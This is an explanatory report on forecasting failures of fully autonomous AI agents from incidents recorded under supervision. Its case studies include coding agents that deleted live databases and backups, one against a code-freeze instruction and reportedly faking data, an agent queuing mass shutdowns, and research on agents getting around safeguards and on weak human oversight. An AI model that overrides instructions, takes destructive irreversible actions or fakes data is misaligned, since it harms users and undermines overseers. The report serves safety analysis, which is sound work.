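# Using incidents from semi-autonomous AI systems to anticipate failures under full autonomy

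## What is being predicted, and from what records

Many AI systems go into service in stages. At first, a person approves the system's actions, watches them or stands ready to take over. If that goes well, the operator later lets the system work alone. Driving automation has followed this path, and software companies are now following it with AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. The supervised stage produces records such as crash reports, complaints, news stories and logs of when someone stopped the system. Regulators, safety engineers and the companies want to use these records to predict what will go wrong when the systems work alone.

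Organisations are already deciding whether to let software agents act without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In that survey, 56% of respondents already let some changes reach live systems on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. If the two samples are comparable, many firms became less willing to remove human review between the surveys.

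### A deleted database

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the data engineering school DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service. He later described the incident, as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. The move relied on Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps an inventory of what it manages. Grigorev had left the inventory file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the account as empty and began building everything again. He saw a long list of new resources, asked the agent why it was creating them, and cancelled the run.

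To clean up, Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile he fetched the old inventory from the other machine and pointed the agent to it. He didn't notice when the agent replaced the current inventory with the old one. The agent then said it would have Terraform delete everything in the inventory, because that was simpler than removing items one at a time. Grigorev thought this "looked logical" and let it run. But the inventory now included the course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's servers, a database holding two and a half years of student work, and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

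The prediction is about how the same agent would have performed without a user. The user caught the first mistake. Without him, that run would have finished, probably leaving a duplicate set of servers and a bill, though this is a guess. He did not catch the second mistake. He saw what the agent proposed and agreed to it, so an unattended agent with the same files would presumably have done the same damage.

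He also caused much of the trouble. He had put both sites under one Terraform setup, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, and he gave the agent the old inventory file halfway through the job. An agent working alone might never have had that file.

### Degrees of autonomy

The usual terms for levels of automation in cars come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE International. It defines six levels, which the trade outlet Inside Autonomous Vehicles summarises by who is in charge. At Level 0 the car gives warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking. A Level 1 feature steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both, while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3 the feature does all the driving, but a human must take over when the system requests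 it. Level 4 needs no driver within limited conditions, such as one mapped city in fair weather, and Level 5 needs no driver anywhere.

A system is semi-autonomous when a person approves its actions, monitors them or can take over. It is fully autonomous when it acts within its assigned conditions and nobody is expected to intervene in time. On the SAE scale, the line falls between Levels 3 and 4. A robotaxi confined to one city is still fully autonomous within it.

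Software agents have no standard of equal standing, but three arrangements cover most of what people do with them:

- Step by step: the agent proposes each action and a person approves it before it runs.
- Monitored: the agent acts without asking, while a person watches and can stop it.
- Unattended: the agent works alone and a person sees the result, or the log, afterwards.

The first two are semi-autonomous and the third is fully autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a finer scale of five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action marked as consequential, so the agent is in effect unattended the rest of the time. An observer can only read the logs and use an emergency off-switch.

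The same paper describes how one agent would operate at all five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI). At the lowest level, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms; at the highest, the agent delivers the finished report. The paper treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is.

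Users also choose how much autonomy a system has. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code and the company's other services, treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment that emerges from the model, the user and the product together. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Grigorev instead reduced his agent's autonomy, removing its permission to run anything within a day of the deletion.

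A deployment's label can also overstate how closely people supervise the system. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour. These were judgment calls, often with more than one reasonable answer, so agreeing with the agent was not necessarily a mistake, but a person who nearly always agrees with the agent is a weak check on it.

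An agent can also act too fast for a person to supervise it effectively. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Few people watching would have understood what was happening before it was over. Some failures recorded as "supervised" thus had no effective supervision, and these are useful for forecasting because they are close to direct samples of what an unattended agent does.

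### Events and measurements

Grigorev's evening supplies an example of most of the terms that the subject needs.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm | The deletion, which took the course platform offline for a day |
| Near miss | An event that would have caused harm had chance, a safeguard or a person not prevented it | The permanent loss of the student records, which Amazon's hidden copy averted |
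| Intervention | A person's act of stopping, correcting or taking over from the system | Grigorev's cancelling of the first run |
| Precursor | An event that contains some, but not all, of the steps of a more serious failure | The first run itself, in which Terraform worked from the wrong inventory but deleted nothing |
| Exposure | The amount of use in which a failure could have occurred | The number of sessions in which an agent is able to delete live infrastructure |
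| Leading indicator | A measurement that changes before the outcome it is used to predict | The share of sessions in which users cancel a deletion, if it climbs before deletions of live data do |

The categories overlap. One event can be an incident because it caused an outage and a near miss because it could have caused permanent loss, and a single cancelled run can involve both an intervention and a precursor. Usage also varies between sources. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the OECD has a wider category, the "hazard", for any event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

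Interventions are the most plentiful of these events and the easiest to misread. In Anthropic's usage study, new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) and experienced users in about 9%. The researchers attribute this to experienced users no longer approving each step and instead stepping in when something needs redirecting. If so, treating interruptions as a leading indicator of failure would wrongly suggest that the agent was getting worse. Not every interruption is a near miss, either. When the researchers had Claude sort the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and 7% came from people who already had enough help to carry on on their own.

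### Three conditions for a warning

A failure under supervision can be used to predict a failure without supervision only if the same failure mode occurs at both levels of autonomy, the record captures it, and someone can recognise the pattern before the system is given more autonomy.

A failure mode is a way in which a system goes wrong, defined by its cause as well as its outcome. Three incidents in which agents deleted data show why the cause matters. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a freeze on all changes, despite instructions not to proceed without human approval (Fortune, 2025). Grigorev's agent violated no such instruction; it did the job it had announced but used the wrong list. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that in September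 2026 another agent deleted the files because it mishandled junctions, a kind of link between folders in Windows. Classifying by outcome alone would group all three together. But Replit's remedy, which automatically separates development databases from live ones, has no obvious bearing on folder links. The distinction also affects forecasting, because three cases of one failure mode would support a much firmer forecast than one case each of three different modes.

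Identifying the cause of an incident takes some judgment. Fortune (2026) traced Grigorev's loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, while Grigorev blamed his own reliance on the agent, untested backups and a database that was too easy to delete. These explanations can all be true. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information it had) and cognitive errors (mistakes in how it read the situation or chose an action). They expect a typical incident to involve a chain of causes of several kinds. To trace that chain, investigators need activity logs and the agent's written reasoning, which public incident databases usually lack.

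That gap makes the first condition hard for outsiders to check. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relayed a Swedish newspaper's account of an agent that erased a finished television season from a production server. The case looks like an unattended version of Grigorev's incident. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" instead of AI. Unless someone publishes the logs, outsiders can't tell whether the two cases share a failure mode, or even whether the second should count as an AI failure.

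Public trackers of AI incidents draw mostly on news reports, and their entries can omit important details, as they did in Grigorev's case. The editors' summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* mentions the outdated inventory, the deletion and the restored copy, but omits his earlier cancellation, which is the most useful detail for forecasting. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) implies that the data was permanently lost. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) also lists "permanent data loss", although Fortune had reported that Lemkin was able to recover the data manually. Grigorev's cancelled run is on record only because a disaster followed it and he wrote a candid post. If he had stopped the second command as well, he probably would not have written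 the post.

The third condition concerns time. Grigorev saw the precursor less than an hour before the deletion and correctly concluded that Terraform was working without its inventory. He still didn't foresee what a delete command would do with the wrong inventory. Organisations have longer than an hour, but they also have far more events to look through, and a pattern that stands out afterwards may have been one oddity among thousands beforehand. In some deployments, users drift into automatic approval session by session, so there is no clear point at which autonomy begins to rise, and it rises without anyone having reviewed the evidence.

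### Reports, failures and use

When several reports do share a failure mode, their number still needs interpreting. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes at least three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. As an equation:

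expected reports = failure rate × exposure × reporting probability

The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as a task or a mile. Exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as "the opportunity for harm to occur", is the number of those units. The reporting probability is the chance that a failure, once it has happened, appears in the record under study.

Suppose an agent destroys data in 2 of every 10,000 tasks, users give it 500,000 tasks in a year, and 5% of these failures reach a public database. We would expect 100 failures and 5 reports. The next year, the developer halves the failure rate, use grows fivefold to 2.5 million tasks, and press interest raises the reporting probability to 8%. We would now expect 250 failures and 20 reports. Reports have quadrupled even though the failure rate per task has halved. Fivefold growth in use is realistic. *The Shift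 to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Exposure may have grown even more, because the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

A report count alone is not enough to separate an agent's failure rate from the probability that a failure is reported. In the first hypothetical year, an agent that failed five times as often, with a reporting probability of 1% instead of 5%, would also produce 5 expected reports. The expected number is an average, so actual counts vary around it. If failures occur independently, a year with 5 expected reports will bring between 2 and 9 about 93% of the time, so a jump from 3 to 7 may be due to chance.

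The values of these three terms apply to one failure mode at one level of autonomy. Removing the supervisor can change all three, because nobody catches the agent's errors, the number of tasks it takes on is no longer limited by a person's attention, and nobody is watching who might report a failure. The agent could therefore fail more often but appear in fewer reports.

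## Sorting failures by what happens when the supervisor leaves

Removing the supervisor makes some failures far more harmful, leaves others as they were and gets rid of a few altogether. An analyst therefore has to sort failure modes before counting them. Four classes are enough:

- Caught failures: the system goes wrong, but a person notices and stops it before it does much harm. Without the person, the harm happens. Grigorev's cancelled first run is a mild example.
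- Missed failures: nobody catches the error at either level of autonomy, often because nothing looks wrong at the time. The harm per task stays about the same.
- Shared-control failures: these come from dividing a job between a person and a machine. A driver stops watching because the car seems to cope, or takes over badly at short notice. Such failures shrink or vanish when the system works alone.
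- Unattended-only failures: these need conditions that supervision mostly prevents, such as hundreds of steps without a check, broad permissions granted in advance, or agents acting on each other's output.

A single incident can belong to more than one class. Grigorev's deletion looks like a missed failure because he approved the command, but he also handed over the old inventory mid-job, which belongs under shared control.

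### A worked example

Suppose a semi-autonomous agent has three failure modes, with invented rates per 10,000 tasks. Type A occurs 20 times and the supervisor catches 95% of the cases, so one causes harm. Type B occurs twice and nobody catches it. Type C, which comes from confused handovers between the supervisor and the agent, occurs three times and causes harm each time. The company then removes the supervisor and changes nothing else.

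| Failure mode (invented figures) | Occurrences under supervision | Harm under supervision | Harm without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: usually caught | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| B: never caught | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C: caused by handover | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total per 10,000 tasks | 25 | 6 | 22 |

Type A is the rarest failure in the harm record but by far the most common once the supervisor leaves, because the supervisor had stopped 19 type A failures before they caused harm. Without the supervisor, the rate is 22 harmful events per 10,000 tasks, before adding any failure that appears only in unattended work. An analyst who had only the harm record would worry most about handovers. A more careful analyst, who realised that handover failures would disappear, would do even worse. They would subtract those three, predict 3 harmful events per 10,000 tasks and conclude that the company was about to halve its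 risk. A company that wants to forecast therefore has to log interventions as well as harm.

If a supervisor catches a share *c* of the cases of a failure mode, removing the supervisor multiplies the resulting harm by 1/(1 − *c*), provided the failure stays as frequent and every catch prevents the harm. A 95% catch rate gives a multiplier of 20, a 50% rate gives 2, and a 10% rate gives about 1.1. Harm recorded under supervision therefore understates harm under full autonomy most for the failures that supervisors catch most often.

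### How much users of coding agents catch

Coding agents are a good place to look for real catch rates, because people run the same product under different degrees of supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated check would by default replace the user's approval of each action, and it reported more figures on how people use the product. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

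Careful people could still approve 97% of prompts, since most were probably for routine commands. To find out what people miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

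By the formula above, removing supervisors with a 13.6% catch rate would raise harm from such commands by only about 16%. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the testers stopped 6 of those. Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, and the testers worked in a purpose-built environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. People guarding their own files may well catch more, but the catch rate would have to be several times higher for this kind of approval to be a strong safeguard.

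The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is of limited use for forecasting because it covers only flagged sessions, and because in auto mode software did the checking instead of a person. An agent with neither a person nor software checking it could do much worse than either group.

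Catch rates also depend on how visible the failure is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, and some misread evidence of the defect that was in front of them. A log of interventions will therefore overrepresent visible failures. Silent failures mostly belong with the missed failures, so removing the supervisor affects them less.

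Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Such an action can delete data or expose a password and leave no trace in the finished code. The same developer may therefore catch most bugs but few destructive commands, and an average of the two catch rates would predict neither well.

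A company that logged only interruptions would miss most of the corrections users make. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back in some way after roughly 46% of prompts. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, has a convenient scheme for sorting pushback: the user corrects the agent's work, rejects it, interrupts the agent before it finishes, or redirects it to another approach. Since many interventions avert no harm, each log entry also needs a judgment about what would have happened without the intervention.

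People sometimes correct an agent's work without telling the agent or anyone else. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version. People presumably threw out some of the rest because it was wrong.

### Ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic explanation of why people supervise machines badly. It is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator with whatever they can't work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse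 at both.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, so a once expert operator who now only monitors may handle the controls like a beginner. It also requires a sense of what the plant is doing. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get it, but someone responding to an emergency doesn't have that time. And because people usually take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than normal.

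Monitoring is also difficult. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, if the computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

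Researchers call the resulting lapse automation complacency, which means that people watch a system too little, usually because it seldom fails. In the invented example, suppose the developer halves type A failures from 20 to 10 per 10,000 tasks, and the supervisor, now less watchful because of the improvement, catches 90% instead of 95%. One case still causes harm, so a forecaster looking only at the harm record would miss both the improvement in the agent and the decline in supervision.

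Some evidence suggests a similar drift among people who review agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in reviewers' behaviour, but the language of their reviews did not deteriorate as habituation might predict. The higher approval rate also doesn't show that reviewers caught a smaller share of errors, because some of those approvals may have been deserved. Ruling that out would require checking how many of the later approvals were mistakes.

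Bainbridge also warned that the people monitoring automated plants at the time were former manual operators, "riding on their skills", and that their successors could not be expected to have the same skills. This concern applies directly to software. Most of today's supervisors of coding agents learned to program without such agents, so a catch rate that a company measures now may not hold for its next generation of staff. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly proposes that people who oversee agents regularly practice the underlying task without AI.

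### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, reconstructs the last seconds before the impact in detail.

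The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, only braking harder than the software's limit would have prevented the crash. In that situation, the software was designed to delay braking for one second, to guard against false alarms and let the operator take control.

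The operator was looking down until about a second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards where she had put it. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

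The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had gone from two operators in each car to one, so nobody else was watching the road and the remaining operator had more to do. The cars had cameras facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

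The Tempe crash is a standard example of a shared-control failure, but only part of it belongs in that class. The operator's inattention belongs there, and so does part of the software's pause before braking, which made sense only if someone was ready to act during it. The software's inability to predict the path of someone crossing mid-block would have remained in a car without an operator. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians during tests, and presumably they took over when they had to. If so, this was a caught failure that the operator missed that night. An analyst who attributed the whole crash to human inattention might have concluded that removing the operator would solve the problem. With the same software, that would have left every later jaywalker without the protection of an attentive operator.

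The crash also shows which records to read. In the preceding 18 months, Uber had logged 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. One car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane. In the remaining case, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, which may itself be a small shared-control failure. None of these incidents pointed towards a pedestrian death. But between April 2017 and February 2018, the company's infrequent video checks had identified 18 operators who broke the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It therefore had direct evidence before the crash that supervision was failing.

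### Failures that need an unattended system

Supervised records are least informative about unattended-only failures. Suppose each step in a long chain has a 1% chance (another invented figure) of introducing an error that later steps build on. If a person checks the work every 10 steps, about 10% of the stretches between checks will contain such an error. If nobody checks until step 200, about 87% of 200-step runs will contain one, and the agent may have spent most of its run working from a false premise.

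Existing records include a few long runs. In Anthropic's usage study, the median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% exceeded 45 minutes. These long turns are better evidence about unattended work than the thousands of short ones, although a person may have been watching some of them.

Permissions tend to widen because an unattended agent has nobody to ask for access or approval. In the same study, when the agent stopped on its own, it did so 12% of the time to request missing credentials or access and another 11% of the time to get approval before acting. Without a supervisor, the operator must either grant the access beforehand or accept that some tasks will stall, and an operator in a hurry will probably grant too much. Records from the supervised stage can't include failures that depend on access the agent didn't have then.

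When one agent passes its work to another, the second builds on any errors the first made, and no person reads what passes between them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes "oversight saturation", in which activity grows with the number of agents until reviewers can no longer keep up and approve by reflex. This can go unnoticed well before a failure gets past them. As with the nine-second PocketOS deletion, a record labelled as supervised may then already contain the kinds of failure that occur without supervision.

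A near miss at Anthropic suggests how large these failures could be. During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. In a short session with narrow permissions, the same misjudgment might have wasted only an afternoon of someone's work.

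### Which tasks people hand over

Comparing failure rates at two levels of autonomy can mislead us about what supervision contributes, because people choose which tasks to hand over. If they let the agent work alone on easy jobs and supervise it closely on hard ones, its unsupervised failure rate will look low because the work was easy.

An agent might fail on 1 in 1,000 easy tasks and 20 in 1,000 hard ones, whether or not anyone is watching (invented figures again). If 80% of its supervised tasks are hard but only 10% of its unattended tasks are, it will fail on about 16 in 1,000 supervised tasks and about 3 in 1,000 unattended ones. A manager might conclude that the agent does better alone and hand over the hard tasks too, which would sharply raise the unattended failure rate. Comparisons of crash rates between assisted and manual driving have the same problem when drivers use the assistance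 mainly on easy roads.

In practice, though, people don't always hand over the easy work. Anthropic estimated that on its programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The researchers suggest that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who would accept more autonomy on demanding tasks but less where they were responsible for the outcome. In Wu and colleagues' own study, answers varied far more between respondents than between activities for any one respondent. Analysts therefore have to consider who is delegating as well as what is delegated, and can't assume that records of unattended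 work come from easy tasks.

In *SWE-chat*, a security scanner found 0.15 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when users worked on the code with the agent, and 0.47 when they left all the writing to it. Users who leave all the writing to an agent may differ in skill and may be building different things, so we can't attribute the whole gap to looser supervision. Users pushed back at about the same rate in both arrangements, but the objections of those who delegated everything evidently weren't enough to keep the vulnerabilities out.

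### When the model changes too

The worked example assumed that the company removed the supervisor and changed nothing else, which companies rarely do. They tend to grant more autonomy when a better model arrives, and they often change the system's permissions at the same time. The old incidents may then describe a system that is no longer in service. In Anthropic's figures for its own staff, for example, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models, more trusting users and product improvements could all have contributed, and the totals don't show how much each did.

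Whether an old incident still applies depends mainly on its cause. If the cause was what Ezell and colleagues call a system factor, such as a flaw in training, a new version may have removed it. The best test is to replay the incident, as Uber did after the Tempe crash by simulating the same circumstances with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. If that simulation was accurate, the crash is no longer much evidence of how the later software would treat someone crossing mid-block, but it is just as informative as before about what happens when a company puts one person in a car to watch a system that rarely fails.

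Contextual factors usually remain when the model is replaced. If an agent's credentials allow it to delete a live database along with the backups, a new model with the same credentials can too, even if it is less likely to try. Such incidents stay relevant until someone changes the permissions. Cognitive errors are harder to classify because they arise from the other two kinds of factor. A new model may not repeat a misreading that came from poor training, but it could easily repeat one that came from an ambiguous instruction still in use.

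Old incidents fairly predictably overstate the danger when a system's access has narrowed and understate it when access has widened. The effect of greater capability is harder to predict, since a better model makes fewer mistakes but can also get further with a bad plan. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects cases of agents disregarding instructions and getting around safeguards, and treats them as precursors that could develop into much more serious behaviour as models improve. That is a conjecture, and better training might equally make such behaviour rarer. But a new model alone doesn't justify discarding the old incidents. Someone has to show, by replaying them or tracing their causes, that the new system would behave differently.

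## Whether minor events predict major accidents in other industries

Disasters are rare and small mishaps are common, so safety engineers have tried for almost a century to forecast disasters from mishaps. This has worked in some industries and badly misled people in others.

### Heinrich's triangle

The most famous attempt to relate minor accidents to major ones is H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. These numbers are usually drawn as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich thought minor injuries were the most valuable clues to the causes of accidents. Many safety managers took this to mean that cutting minor accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

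Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers. The safety consultant Fred Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, reported that attempts to find the original research had failed, and that even the co-author of a later edition had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich also changed his description of the accidents without explanation. He wrote in the first edition that all 330 had the same cause, in the second that they were "similar", and in the third that they also involved the same person. He did not mention a study of more than 5,000 cases until 1959. By his ratio, over 4,500 of those cases would have injured nobody, and companies rarely kept files on such events. Manuele doubts that the database ever existed. It is also unclear whether the data came from one workplace or a whole industry, according to *Heinrich Revisited*, a 2020 study of the triangle in mining.

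Many people also misread the top of the triangle. Heinrich counted an injury as major if it was reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner, which included almost any injury that needed more than first aid. His ratio therefore mostly compares very small harms with fairly small ones, and does not estimate how many near misses precede a death.

Later data fit a fixed ratio poorly. Manuele cites figures on American workers' compensation claims from 1999 to 2003. The frequency of claims under $2,000 fell about three times as much as that of claims worth $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times as much as that of claims above $50,000. Serious injuries became rarer, but much more slowly than minor ones. These figures combine all kinds of workplaces, though, and the cost of a claim is only a rough guide to the injury's severity.

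A better test is to follow individual workplaces over time. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) tracked more than 25,000 establishments and found that those with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death later. Whether the numbers formed a triangle depended on how the researchers divided incidents by severity. So minor incidents give some information about the risk of death, but we can't estimate the number of deaths by multiplying minor incidents by a fixed ratio.

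A fixed ratio between minor and major events fails most badly when the two have different causes. Suppose falls at a chemical plant cause 300 minor injuries and 0.1 deaths in an average year, while leaks cause 2 minor injuries and 0.2 deaths (invented figures). If the plant halves its falls by installing better handrails but neglects its pipes, so that leaks double, minor injuries drop from 302 to 154 a year while expected deaths rise from 0.3 to 0.45.

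### The Texas City explosion

Something similar happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. Workers were restarting a unit after maintenance, and for more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet, and it showed the level falling while the tower overfilled. Relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a nearby vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

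BP relied on the wrong safety figures before the explosion at its refinery, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". That rate was also the only safety measure in the staff bonus scheme. Meanwhile, the number of times materials escaped containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three people died at the site in 2004. In a survey around the end of that year, workers complained that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophes. The federal workplace safety agency likewise concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

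Some minor events at the refinery did give warning of the 2005 explosion. The same stack had released flammable material eight times before. In February 1994, for example, operators relying on a faulty gauge overfilled another tower in the same unit, and the relief valves sent a large amount of vapour out of the stack. Much the same happened in 2005, except that the released material caught fire. But BP's databases had no record of three of the eight earlier releases and listed the other five as environmental releases. BP and the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, investigated at most three of the eight.

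An analyst who knew about all eight releases would have had good warning from very few events. The injury statistics covered many more events but were falsely reassuring. A company that deploys AI agents could make the same mistake if it tracked total complaints, most of which may concern poor code or wrong answers, and took a drop in the total as evidence that agents had become less likely to delete live data.

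### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have a more careful way to use minor events, dating from an accident with a clear precursor. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. The operators regained control, and the reactor core was unharmed. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. For hours the operators there misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted.

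The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how it works:

1. Plants must report certain kinds of events. A national laboratory checks each report against fixed criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. About 85% of reports go no further.
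2. Analysts place each remaining event in a computer model of the plant. The model sets out the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage, with a probability for each failure. The analysts mark whatever failed as failed and leave other equipment with its usual chance of failing.
3. They then calculate the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. If the reactor never tripped and someone merely found broken equipment, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

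Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power and has two backup generators, each with a 5% chance of failing to start. If both fail, there is a 2% chance that the operators can't restore power in time. (These figures are invented.) If the generators fail independently, the probability of core damage after a power loss is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 20,000. If one generator fails during the event, its failure probability becomes 100% and the probability of core damage rises to 1 in 1,000. That probability measures how close the plant came to core damage, even though it was unharmed.

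The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally counts an event as a precursor if it estimates the probability of core damage, or the increase in that probability, to be at least one in a million, although the threshold is higher for some reactor shutdowns. At one in a thousand, the event becomes a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress. Davis-Besse had a significant precursor in 2002, when its operator discovered cracked nozzles and damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, along with possible faults in the emergency cooling. The NRC estimated that these problems increased the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000. A more ordinary precursor occurred in July 2024, when a reactor at the South Texas Project lost outside power and shut down automatically. The NRC scored it at 4 in a million.

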